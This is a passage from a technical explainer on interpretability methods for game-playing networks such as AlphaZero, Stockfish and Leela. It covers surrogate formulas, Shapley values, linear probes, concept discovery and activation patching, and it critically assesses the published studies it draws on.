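Someone who found the weights (1, 0) would conclude that the network does not use mobility, and someone who found (0, 2) would conclude that it does not use material. More positions of the same kind would not help decide between these conclusions.

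Real concepts are seldom related so exactly, but the side with more pieces usually has more mobility too. In an ordinary least-squares fit with two concepts, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.95 this factor is about 10, so the fit needs about ten times as many positions to estimate the weights as precisely as it would with uncorrelated concepts. A set of 100,000 positions may still be enough.

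Concepts missing from the formula can cause more trouble, because correlated concepts in the formula pick up their influence. For example, the six-term fit has no term for passed pawns. If AlphaZero's value head rewards them, some of that reward could show up as extra weight on material or space. Narrow error bars don't rule out this problem. McGrath and colleagues' error bars come from three separate training runs, and a concept missing from the formula in all three can skew the weights in the same way each time.

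A simple check is to drop one concept and fit again. If the error hardly changes but another concept's weight changes sharply, the sample does not separate the two concepts. A better check is to find pairs of positions that differ in only one of the two concepts, such as the same material with a rook first on an open file and then behind its own pawns. In the table above, lowering mobility from 2 to −1 should leave the output unchanged if the weights are (1, 0), and lower it by 6 if they are (0, 2). Running the network on both positions shows which prediction is closer. Testing the formula on a different kind of position, such as endgames, can also reveal a wrong weight that caused no noticeable error in the original sample.

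Some concepts cannot be separated this way because the rules of chess link them. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. Moving the queen out of danger would leave the king in check, so one cannot change whether the opponent can capture the queen without also changing whether the king is in check. To find out which of the two the network uses, one would have to change its activations instead of the board.

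### Reporting what the formula leaves out

A set of weights means little without the surrogate's error on positions that played no part in the fit. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the average of v. It equals 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average. If the network's values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the surrogate's errors one of 0.2, then R² = 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84.

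A surrogate with a typical error of 0.2 might describe the network's general preferences well but still not help explain a choice between two moves, which often depends on much smaller differences in value. In one of the endgames described earlier, a difference of only 0.04 was enough to make Leela's search switch to the wrong move. It is therefore worth also reporting the surrogate's error on the difference in value between positions that alternative moves lead to.

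The largest errors are also worth examining, because any pattern among them can point to a concept that the surrogate should include. McGrath and colleagues found such a pattern in a related fit, which predicted Stockfish 8's score from AlphaZero's activations. The most extreme errors included 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, and Black's queen could be taken in all of them. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for a half-finished exchange, whereas Stockfish leaves this to its search.

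Even a surrogate with an R² of 1 would show only that the network's output varies with the formula's terms in the positions tested, not that the network computes those terms. Probes cannot replace the fit, though. In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing programs, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between probing results and a concept's importance.

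### Letting a program search for the formula

If a weighted sum fits badly, one can use symbolic regression, in which a program chooses the form of the expression as well as the constants. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) defines it as minimising the average error over a set of short mathematical expressions, and notes that the target can be a trained neural network. Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, which starts with many random expressions, keeps those that fit best, and repeatedly alters them.

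The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes several methods that fit expressions to samples from an existing value function. One scores an expression by how often it leads to the correct action, much as the ranking losses described earlier reward the right order of states. A formula fitted this way may guide decisions well, but its values need not be close to the network's, so it explains the network's choices better than it explains the network's values.

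*Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues, 2019) reports more detailed results for a related problem, in which the program builds a value function from the rules of the task without imitating a network. The main test was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. With the most reliable method in the paper, 28 or 29 of 30 runs, depending on the type of genetic programming, found a formula that succeeded from every starting state tested. One such formula has 100 constants, compared with 122,101 parameters in a deep network from earlier work.

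With a hundred constants, the formula still takes up more than ten printed lines. It contains terms such as the cube of (0.043x₂ − 3.5x₁ + 11), where x₁ is the pendulum's angle and x₂ its speed. An engineer can differentiate or plot it, but no term has an obvious physical meaning. The method was also much less reliable on a harder problem, the double pendulum, whose state consists of four numbers. At most 5 of 30 runs succeeded completely. A chess position needs far more numbers, so symbolic regression there would probably have to start from concepts such as mobility, and would face the same problem of correlation.

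Accuracy was also a poor guide to performance. In a motor-control task, Kubalík and colleagues measured how far each formula was from satisfying the equation that defines the optimal value. One method's lowest error in a run was typically about 0.02, and 22 of its 30 runs found a fully successful formula. Another method's lowest error was typically about 2.6, yet all 30 of its runs found one.

*S-REINFORCE* (2023) cites earlier work in which symbolic value functions gave more stable control than neural networks. This is a good reason to replace a network with a formula, but it does not show that the formula explains the network. If the formula controls the system better, its values must differ from the network's in some states where the difference affects control.

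### Removing one piece at a time

The weights of a surrogate describe averages over many positions. To explain a single evaluation, one can remove a piece, evaluate the position again and record the change. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) did this with Stockfish 17 for about 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games. They then divided the median change for each type of piece by the median change for a pawn.

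| Method | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to AlphaZero's game results | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Removing the piece (Stockfish 17) | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The values for the knight and bishop agree well, but those for the rook and queen are much lower. Tang and colleagues suggest that the evaluation saturates, because a player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose, so losing a queen instead cannot make the player's prospects much worse. The invented weights above show the same effect. Removing a queen from a level position changes v̂ by 0.89 and removing a pawn changes it by 0.15, so the queen appears to be worth 6 pawns instead of 9.3.

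Saturation is probably not the whole explanation, because it should also lower the knight and bishop values a little, and they came out slightly higher. The positions averaged about 23 pieces and pawns, not counting the kings, so many rooks may still have been shut in behind their own pawns.

Tang and colleagues also point out that removing one piece at a time ignores interactions between pieces. When a bishop supports the queen's attack, for example, each loses some of its value without the other.

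### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total among the pieces in a way that accounts for interactions. For example, an evaluation might be 0 with neither the queen nor the bishop, 9 with the queen alone, 3 with the bishop alone and 14 with both. The first step is to add the two pieces in each possible order and record how much each one changes the evaluation.

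| Order | Queen adds | Bishop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queen first | 9 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Bishop first | 14 − 3 = 11 | 3 |
| Average | 10 | 4 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 14. Removing each piece from the full position would give 11 for the queen and 5 for the bishop. These add up to 16 because the 2 points that the pieces gain by working together are counted twice. Shapley values split those 2 points equally, but they don't show that the pieces work together, since a queen worth 10 and a bishop worth 4 with no interaction would get the same values.

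For a position with n pieces, the value of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and f is the evaluation with only those pieces on the board. The factor in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

Spinnato (2025) applied this to chess engines in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. The kings always stay on the board, and a formula turns the engine's score into White's probability of winning, which is 0.5 when only the kings are left. In one position, White's active rook contributes 0.56 in White's favour, while Black's trapped rook contributes only 0.32 in Black's. In a comparison on one position, Stockfish gave a white rook a much higher value than Black's queen, whereas Leela gave them similar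 values.

Spinnato presents selected examples like these but doesn't test whether the explanations help players. The engine searched each reduced position for a tenth of a second, so the values reflect both the network and the search. The number of subsets to evaluate grows quickly, since n pieces have 2ⁿ subsets. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which gives 16,384 subsets and takes about five minutes, whereas 23 such pieces would give over eight million subsets.

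*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared Stockfish's neural evaluation with its hand-written one. According to Spinnato, the comparison used Shapley values for concepts such as material, passed pawns and king safety. This version gives broader explanations, but they again depend on which concepts are included.

### Positions unlike any in training

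Most of the positions used to compute a piece's Shapley value are very different from the one on the board. The formula gives a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of pieces, to the comparison that removes only that piece from the actual position. For 14 pieces, this is about 7%, and the other 93% goes to comparisons in which at least one other piece is also missing. In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because White could give checkmate without it in several of these reduced positions. That doesn't mean White could give mate if the pawn alone were removed from the actual position.

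Many reduced positions could never arise in a game, and a few are illegal. When a position is illegal, Spinnato gives the move to the other side and, if it is still illegal, scores it as a draw. Both fixes can distort the result. For example, an attacked queen may be safe only if its owner moves next, so changing the turn can affect the score more than the piece under study does.

The problem is worse for a network without search. The tic-tac-toe agents described earlier made their largest errors in positions that were rare in training, and a Shapley value would average such errors into the explanation. AlphaZero's network also takes the seven preceding positions as input, so anyone who removes a piece has to decide whether to remove it from those too. Repeating the calculation with only one or two pieces removed at a time is a useful check. If the ranking of the pieces changes a lot, the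 original values depended heavily on nearly empty boards.

### Saliency maps for chess and Go

A saliency map colours the parts of an input that matter most for an output. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents one for chess and Go that explains the choice of a move. The method removes a piece and gives it a high score if the chosen move becomes less attractive relative to the others, while the other moves compare with each other roughly as before. A queen whose removal makes every move equally worse therefore gets a low score.

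In a user study, 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map. They solved 56.67% without a map and 72.41% with the new one. Players did worse with two older kinds of map, solving 40.84% and 24.60%. The paper's text describes the kind with the 24.60% result as slightly better than no map, which contradicts its figures. The older maps highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the solution, or too few pieces to be useful.

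The study shows that the new maps can be good hints, but not that they describe how the program chose its move. A strong player could mark the important pieces by hand, and those marks might help the solvers just as much. For their main chess experiments, Puri and colleagues used Stockfish 10, which had a hand-written evaluation and relied on search. They also applied the method to a chess program with a neural network, but give only example maps for it. The method also shares the weaknesses of removing pieces one by one. It can create invalid positions, it ignores interactions between pieces, and it can't show that an empty square or open file matters, because there is nothing there to remove.

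## Finding concepts in the network's activations

Probes use the activations between a network's input and its output, which surrogates ignore. Probing can support only decoding claims, but it is often the first step in looking inside a learned heuristic because it can cover hundreds of concepts, every layer and every stage of training.

### How to train and check a probe

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero as follows.

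1. Write the concept as a function c(s) that gives a number for every position. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 functions of their own, such as whether the side to move has both bishops.
2. Collect positions, and record c(s) and the network's activations for each. They drew on 100,000 human games, removed duplicate positions, and sampled up to 100,000 for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sample so that half the positions had the concept. Without this step, a probe for a concept that occurs in 2% of positions could be right 98% of the time by always answering no.
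3. Train a separate probe for each layer and each checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Score each probe on the test positions.
5. Compare the scores with those of control probes.

For a numerical concept, the probe is g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations in the layer. Training chooses w and b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c(s))² + λ‖w‖₁,

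where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. (A similar penalty applies to b.) Each layer has so many activations that a probe could fit accidents of the sample, and the penalty discourages this by pushing most of the weights to zero. The validation positions serve to choose λ. For a yes-or-no concept, the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns w·z + b into a probability.

The score for numerical concepts is r², the same measure as the R² used for surrogates. For yes-or-no concepts it is 2a − 1, where a is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

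One control trains the probe on the raw input, which shows how much a linear formula can recover without the network. Another replaces the concept with random numbers. Success at predicting these on new positions would indicate a flaw in the procedure, but this control scored zero everywhere. The published version adds a comparison with an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues needed it because a layer has more than twice as many numbers as the input, which might help a probe even if the network has learned nothing. A network with random weights has the same advantage, so any further gain must come from training.

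### What the probes found in AlphaZero

By 64,000 training steps, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. The r² had been very low until about 16,000 steps. Probes could read many other concepts from about 32,000 steps, which is also when king safety and mobility gained weight in the surrogate formulas. A second training run gave similar results.

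For most concepts, the probe's score rises over roughly the first ten layers and then levels off. This is partly because each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to compute where a bishop can move on a long diagonal. A probe can therefore detect an attack on the queen from a neighbouring square at an earlier layer than an attack from across the board.

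Mate threats, where the opponent could give checkmate in one move, became easier to read from the activations all the way through the network. The network therefore represents at least some consequences of the opponent's moves without any help from the search.

By contrast, Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance were most readable in an early layer of well-trained networks and much less so in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probes can't distinguish these explanations. Someone who looked only at the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had never computed threats.

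The difference in piece counts, by contrast, became easier to read from the activations in deeper layers. Stockfish's material score also depends on where the pieces stand, so AlphaZero may encode the counts but value the pieces differently from Stockfish.

This result also shows a weakness of the raw-input control. The difference in piece counts is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so a linear probe without a penalty could compute it exactly from the input. The sparse probe could not do this before training, because the sum needs small contributions from hundreds of inputs and the penalty discourages using that many. A rise above the control may therefore mean that the network has gathered scattered information into a few activations, even if that information was already linear in the input.

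Some concepts were hard to read from any layer. Many involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The penalty may again partly explain this, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

### What the largest errors revealed

The 12 outliers mentioned earlier, in which Black's queen could be taken, came from the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. McGrath and colleagues selected the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) with the largest squared errors. The 12 outliers were all the positions in that group where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did.

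Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's, and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board and puts White about nine pawns behind, though the next move will restore the balance. Stockfish's search plays out the exchange before applying the formula, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so AlphaZero's network has to allow for the recapture. A probe that relies on the network's activations will tend to rate White higher than the formula does.

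The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if White could take a queen in one position out of ten, the odds that White could do so in 12 independent positions would be one in a trillion. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, so they did not search for a tidy example. Their explanation for the pattern is still a hypothesis, which one could test by comparing the errors before, during and after many queen exchanges.

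### Probing and testing behaviour in Hex

McGrath and colleagues could show only that AlphaZero's activations contain chess concepts. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of behaviour in Hex, a board game in which players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The researchers studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training.

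They tested nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the opponent can't stop the pieces from connecting.

For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with the same pieces scattered, so a probe could not detect the pattern by counting pieces. As a control, they trained probes on boards whose cells had all been rearranged in the same way. These boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. A concept's selectivity score is probe accuracy on the ordinary boards minus probe accuracy on the rearranged ones.

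The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern, on which the agent could win only by using the pattern correctly. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the patterns that help connect pieces. It did less well with dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. In a quarter of these tests, it still wasted a move on a dead cell, probably because it learns from wins and losses and so isn't penalised for a wasted move that doesn't change the result.

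More surprisingly, the agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes became more accurate, and moves chosen by search improved before those chosen by the policy head. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds a pattern first and that training then builds it into the network. This explanation fits how AlphaZero trains its policy head, but the timing alone does not prove it. A linear probe might also miss an early, nonlinear form of the concept.

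Probes worked best in the final layers when completing the pattern would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when the pattern would only be useful later. The final layers may mainly encode information relevant to the next move, or an immediate win may take more layers to recognise because it depends on the whole chain across the board.

An agent could pass many of the behavioural tests just by following one general rule, which is to interrupt any chain that is about to win. The researchers point out that scores differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the patterns matter too. They did not check whether the agent played badly on the boards where the probe failed.

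### Probes in Stockfish's network

Stockfish's network is much shallower than AlphaZero's. Pálsson and Björnsson probed version 14.1 at the input and after the first hidden layer, using 100,000 positions. They went no deeper because the network then sends each position to one of eight sub-networks, according to how many pieces are left.

All the concepts tested were more readable after the first layer. The largest contrast was between two terms of the hand-written evaluation, "winnable" and "space". The probe's score for winnable, which lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while its score for space barely changed. This fits the surrogate analysis, in which winnable contributed more to the network's output than any term except material, and space contributed very little.

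King safety was hard to read from the network's activations, and the hand-written version of it contributed little to the surrogate. The network still takes king safety into account, but seems to assess it in a way for which nobody had written a function. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two evaluations favored opposite sides, and found that the network usually judged attacks on the king better. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately.

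The network also detected forks and upcoming pawn promotions without search. It has no policy head, so a network can represent such threats without learning to predict moves.

Their figures don't make clear how much of the variation in the network's output the hand-written terms explain. The text gives a share of less than half, but the terms' Shapley contributions, which should add up to that share, come to about three quarters.

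### Does a readable concept matter to the network?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) tested whether the concepts that probes detect most accurately are also the most important ones. They retrained Stockfish's network from scratch several times, each time leaving out the positions that contained a certain concept. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular one, and they used its loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance.

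| Concept left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was meant to be irrelevant, and its loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

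Probe accuracy correlated with these losses at about 0.7. Accuracy was highest for the queen and lowest for the dark-square pawns. But probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much. The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only six concepts. The standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.96.

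Pálsson and Björnsson got a better measure of each concept's importance by subtracting the probe's accuracy on the restricted network from its accuracy on the regular one. This difference correlated with the Elo loss at 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the type of probe. A probe can often read a concept because the input makes it easy, and the subtraction removes that part of the accuracy. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not make probe accuracy a better measure of importance.

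Leaving positions out of training may also remove other useful lessons, so the Elo loss is not a pure measure of one concept's value. The surrogates do suggest that the intended change took place. For example, the network trained without positions where only one side had the bishop pair gave the second bishop a lower value. The method also requires complete retraining for every concept, which would take far too much compute for many networks.

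### Objections to probing

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose a network encodes how many bishops a player has but not the colour of the squares they stand on. A probe for "has a bishop on each colour" would still be almost perfectly accurate, because a player with two bishops nearly always has one on each colour. Held-out positions do not solve this problem, because the two concepts coincide there too. As with surrogates, one remedy is to use positions that separate the concepts, in this case the rare ones where a player has promoted a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour. The scattered pieces in the Hex study served a similar purpose.

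McGrath and colleagues used sparse linear probes so that the probes would not compute the concepts themselves, but a sparse probe can miss information that the network contains. Suppose 64 activations, one per square, each indicate whether the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. A sparse probe may use only the activations for squares where this happens often. It would then score below 1 even though the network encodes the complete answer.

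Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated a more serious failure with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The network compressed a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then restored it almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became less accurate at detecting whether White had a queen, while probes on the restored position had increasing or perfect accuracy. The network computes the restored position from those 32 numbers alone, so they must have contained the information. A small neural network used as a probe followed the true trend more closely.

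In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their logistic-regression probes recognised six strategic themes with 70–85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in layer 15 of 18, not much better than guessing. They conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts. The autoencoder results suggest that the concepts may instead remain in a form these probes cannot detect. Their neural probe showed the same decline, which counts against this explanation, but it was less accurate overall, perhaps because they had only 1,500 standard positions.

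Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, less than the 10–20% they give in their summary. They take the drop as a sign that the network has memorised patterns instead of learning general concepts. But the probes may have relied on cues from ordinary chess that are missing in Chess960, so the drop could come from the probes even if the network represents the concepts equally well in both games.

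No particular value of r² shows that a concept is present, so McGrath and colleagues rely on comparisons between layers and checkpoints. A sharp rise during training is good evidence that the network has begun to compute something relevant to the concept, whatever the final value. A middling score is a reason to examine the probe's errors. If the probe is right in one kind of position and wrong in another, the network may use a narrower version of the concept. Scores are harder to interpret for concepts that include a judgement. A low score for "threats", for example, might mean that the network does not detect them or that it weighs them differently from Stockfish's programmers.

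### Looking for concepts without names

Every probe begins with a concept that someone has already defined. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes many activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. AlphaZero's layers have 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, and none of them is negative. The method approximates the table of activations Z, with one row per square and 256 columns, as

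Z ≈ ΩF.

Each row of F is a pattern, called a factor, and Ω gives the amount of each factor on each square. No entry in F or Ω may be negative, so factors can only add to each other. The researchers obtained 36 factors in each of 20 layers, 720 in all, and displayed each one by shading the board according to Ω.

Some factors were easy to recognise. One in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to highlight good moves. Most of the factors in later layers remain unexplained. Shading the board also assumes that the activations for a square describe that square, which the network's design makes more likely but does not guarantee. A label based on a few dozen pictures is a hypothesis that still needs testing, ideally by predicting how the factor will respond to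 a change in the position and then making that change.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used the search to find concepts that unfold over several moves. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something that the network learned late. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

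v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a rejected one. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁. (As written, a vector of zeros would qualify, so a working version needs a margin or a fixed scale.) If the preferred line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

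Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 5) along the rejected line. The vector v = (1, 0) meets the condition because 3 is above 1 and 4 is above 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where 2 is below 5. The first activation is therefore a candidate for what distinguishes the two plans.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of this work, tested a simpler version of the method on concepts that already have names. On new positions, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for the themes of a set of strategy puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. These results show that such vectors can capture known concepts, but not that every vector found without labels corresponds to one.

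### Filtering the candidates

Many of the vectors described only a single position or something players already knew, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples.

1. Find positions, called prototypes, where the vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one.
2. Choose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them.
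3. Train the student to match the final version's policy head on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the remaining prototypes, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Students trained on prototypes improved much more on the test positions. They also improved on random positions, though less, so part of what they learned was general skill. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

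The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then extracted the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the human ones did, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The test compares positions that occur in games, not what people know, so a concept might pass even if grandmasters understand it but seldom have the chance to play it.

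### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never named or described the concepts to the grandmasters.

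| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but these counts give 9. The preprint's 44% after teaching would fit 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, this weakness lets White sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the researchers think AlphaZero combines it with other ideas in a new way. They admit their descriptions may not capture the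 whole concept.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. One concept that a player apparently failed to learn involved giving up material and some king safety for space. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of whole-number gains that fits these results has a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

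The improvement may also have causes other than the concepts. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and randomly splitting them into two sets of four does little to even this out. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for unusual moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. The scores may, however, understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help separate learning a concept from learning AlphaZero's general style. The study included such a comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

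## Changing the activations to see what the network uses

A probe shows only what information can be read from a layer. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations and see how the output responds. Leela Chess Zero suits these experiments because its design lets researchers change what the network has computed about one square without changing what it has computed about the others.

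### How Leela processes a position

The following studies examine a version of Leela that is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every layer has 768 activations for each square.

Each layer works in two stages. First, 24 attention heads move information between squares. For each square, a head computes 64 weights that add up to 1, and these determine how much information that square receives from each of the 64 squares. One head therefore has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights for a position. A feed-forward stage then processes each square's activations separately.

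After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). The value head combines the activations of all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) started from a guess based on this design. If the network has to store information about its next move on that move's squares, it may also store information about later moves on those moves' squares.

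### Activation patching

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's moves separately. Activation patching can test whether Leela's choice of the knight move depends on what it has computed about h4.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p that it gives to the best move.
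2. Change one detail of the board, such as a single pawn, so that this move is no longer good. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again. At one layer, replace the activations of one square with those saved from the altered board.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the new probability p′ of the best move.
5. Compute the fall in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)] − log[p′/(1 − p′)].
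6. Repeat this for every square and every layer.

For example, a fall of 1.88 lowers a probability from 50% to 13%. A large fall means the output depends on something that differs between the two sets of activations.

The choice of altered board matters because if it differs from the original in many ways, patching almost any square will change the output. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for each puzzle and used a much weaker network to choose among them. They kept a change only if it cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log-odds by no more than 0.2. Patching then targets information that Leela uses and the weak network does not.

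They selected the puzzles in a similar way. From 900,000 puzzles on Lichess, they removed those where the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, and those where Leela gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that there was one clear line of play. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

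In the early layers, patching the square where the two boards differ has the largest effect, and in the last layers, patching the target square of the first move does. Both results follow from the design of the network. But in the middle layers, patching the target square of the third move also has a large effect. Jenner and colleagues found that patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle.

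The pattern was much the same when they measured the value head's log-odds of a win instead, so the result supports a claim about what Leela uses to evaluate positions as well as to choose moves.

They then patched the attention heads one at a time to find how this information reaches the first move. Head 12 in layer 12, or L12H12, had by far the largest average effect on the policy. This head often moves information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. In the example, the key attention weight controls how much information moves from h4 to g6. Setting the corresponding weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

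Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights match the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from moving information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops, using only puzzles that continue beyond the third move. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for the other piece types had little effect.

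Finally, they trained a probe to find the target square of the third move. If h_y is the list of activations for square y, and t is the target square of the first move, the probe gives y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t),

where training sets the matrices U and V, and it picks the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of the puzzles, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The selection of puzzles helps here, because a third move is only predictable if the line is forced.

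The selection of puzzles also limits how far the results apply. Many of the solutions begin with a sacrifice, so the opponent captures the piece that has just moved in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the key weight in L12H12 even had less effect than zeroing all the others.

Jenner's 2024 post, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The paper also notes that it does not describe precisely how Leela might carry out the look-ahead, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

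### Look-ahead, search or pattern recognition

Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches. A search compares several lines of play, and their experiments cover only one. A network could look ahead without searching, for instance by examining one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line fails.

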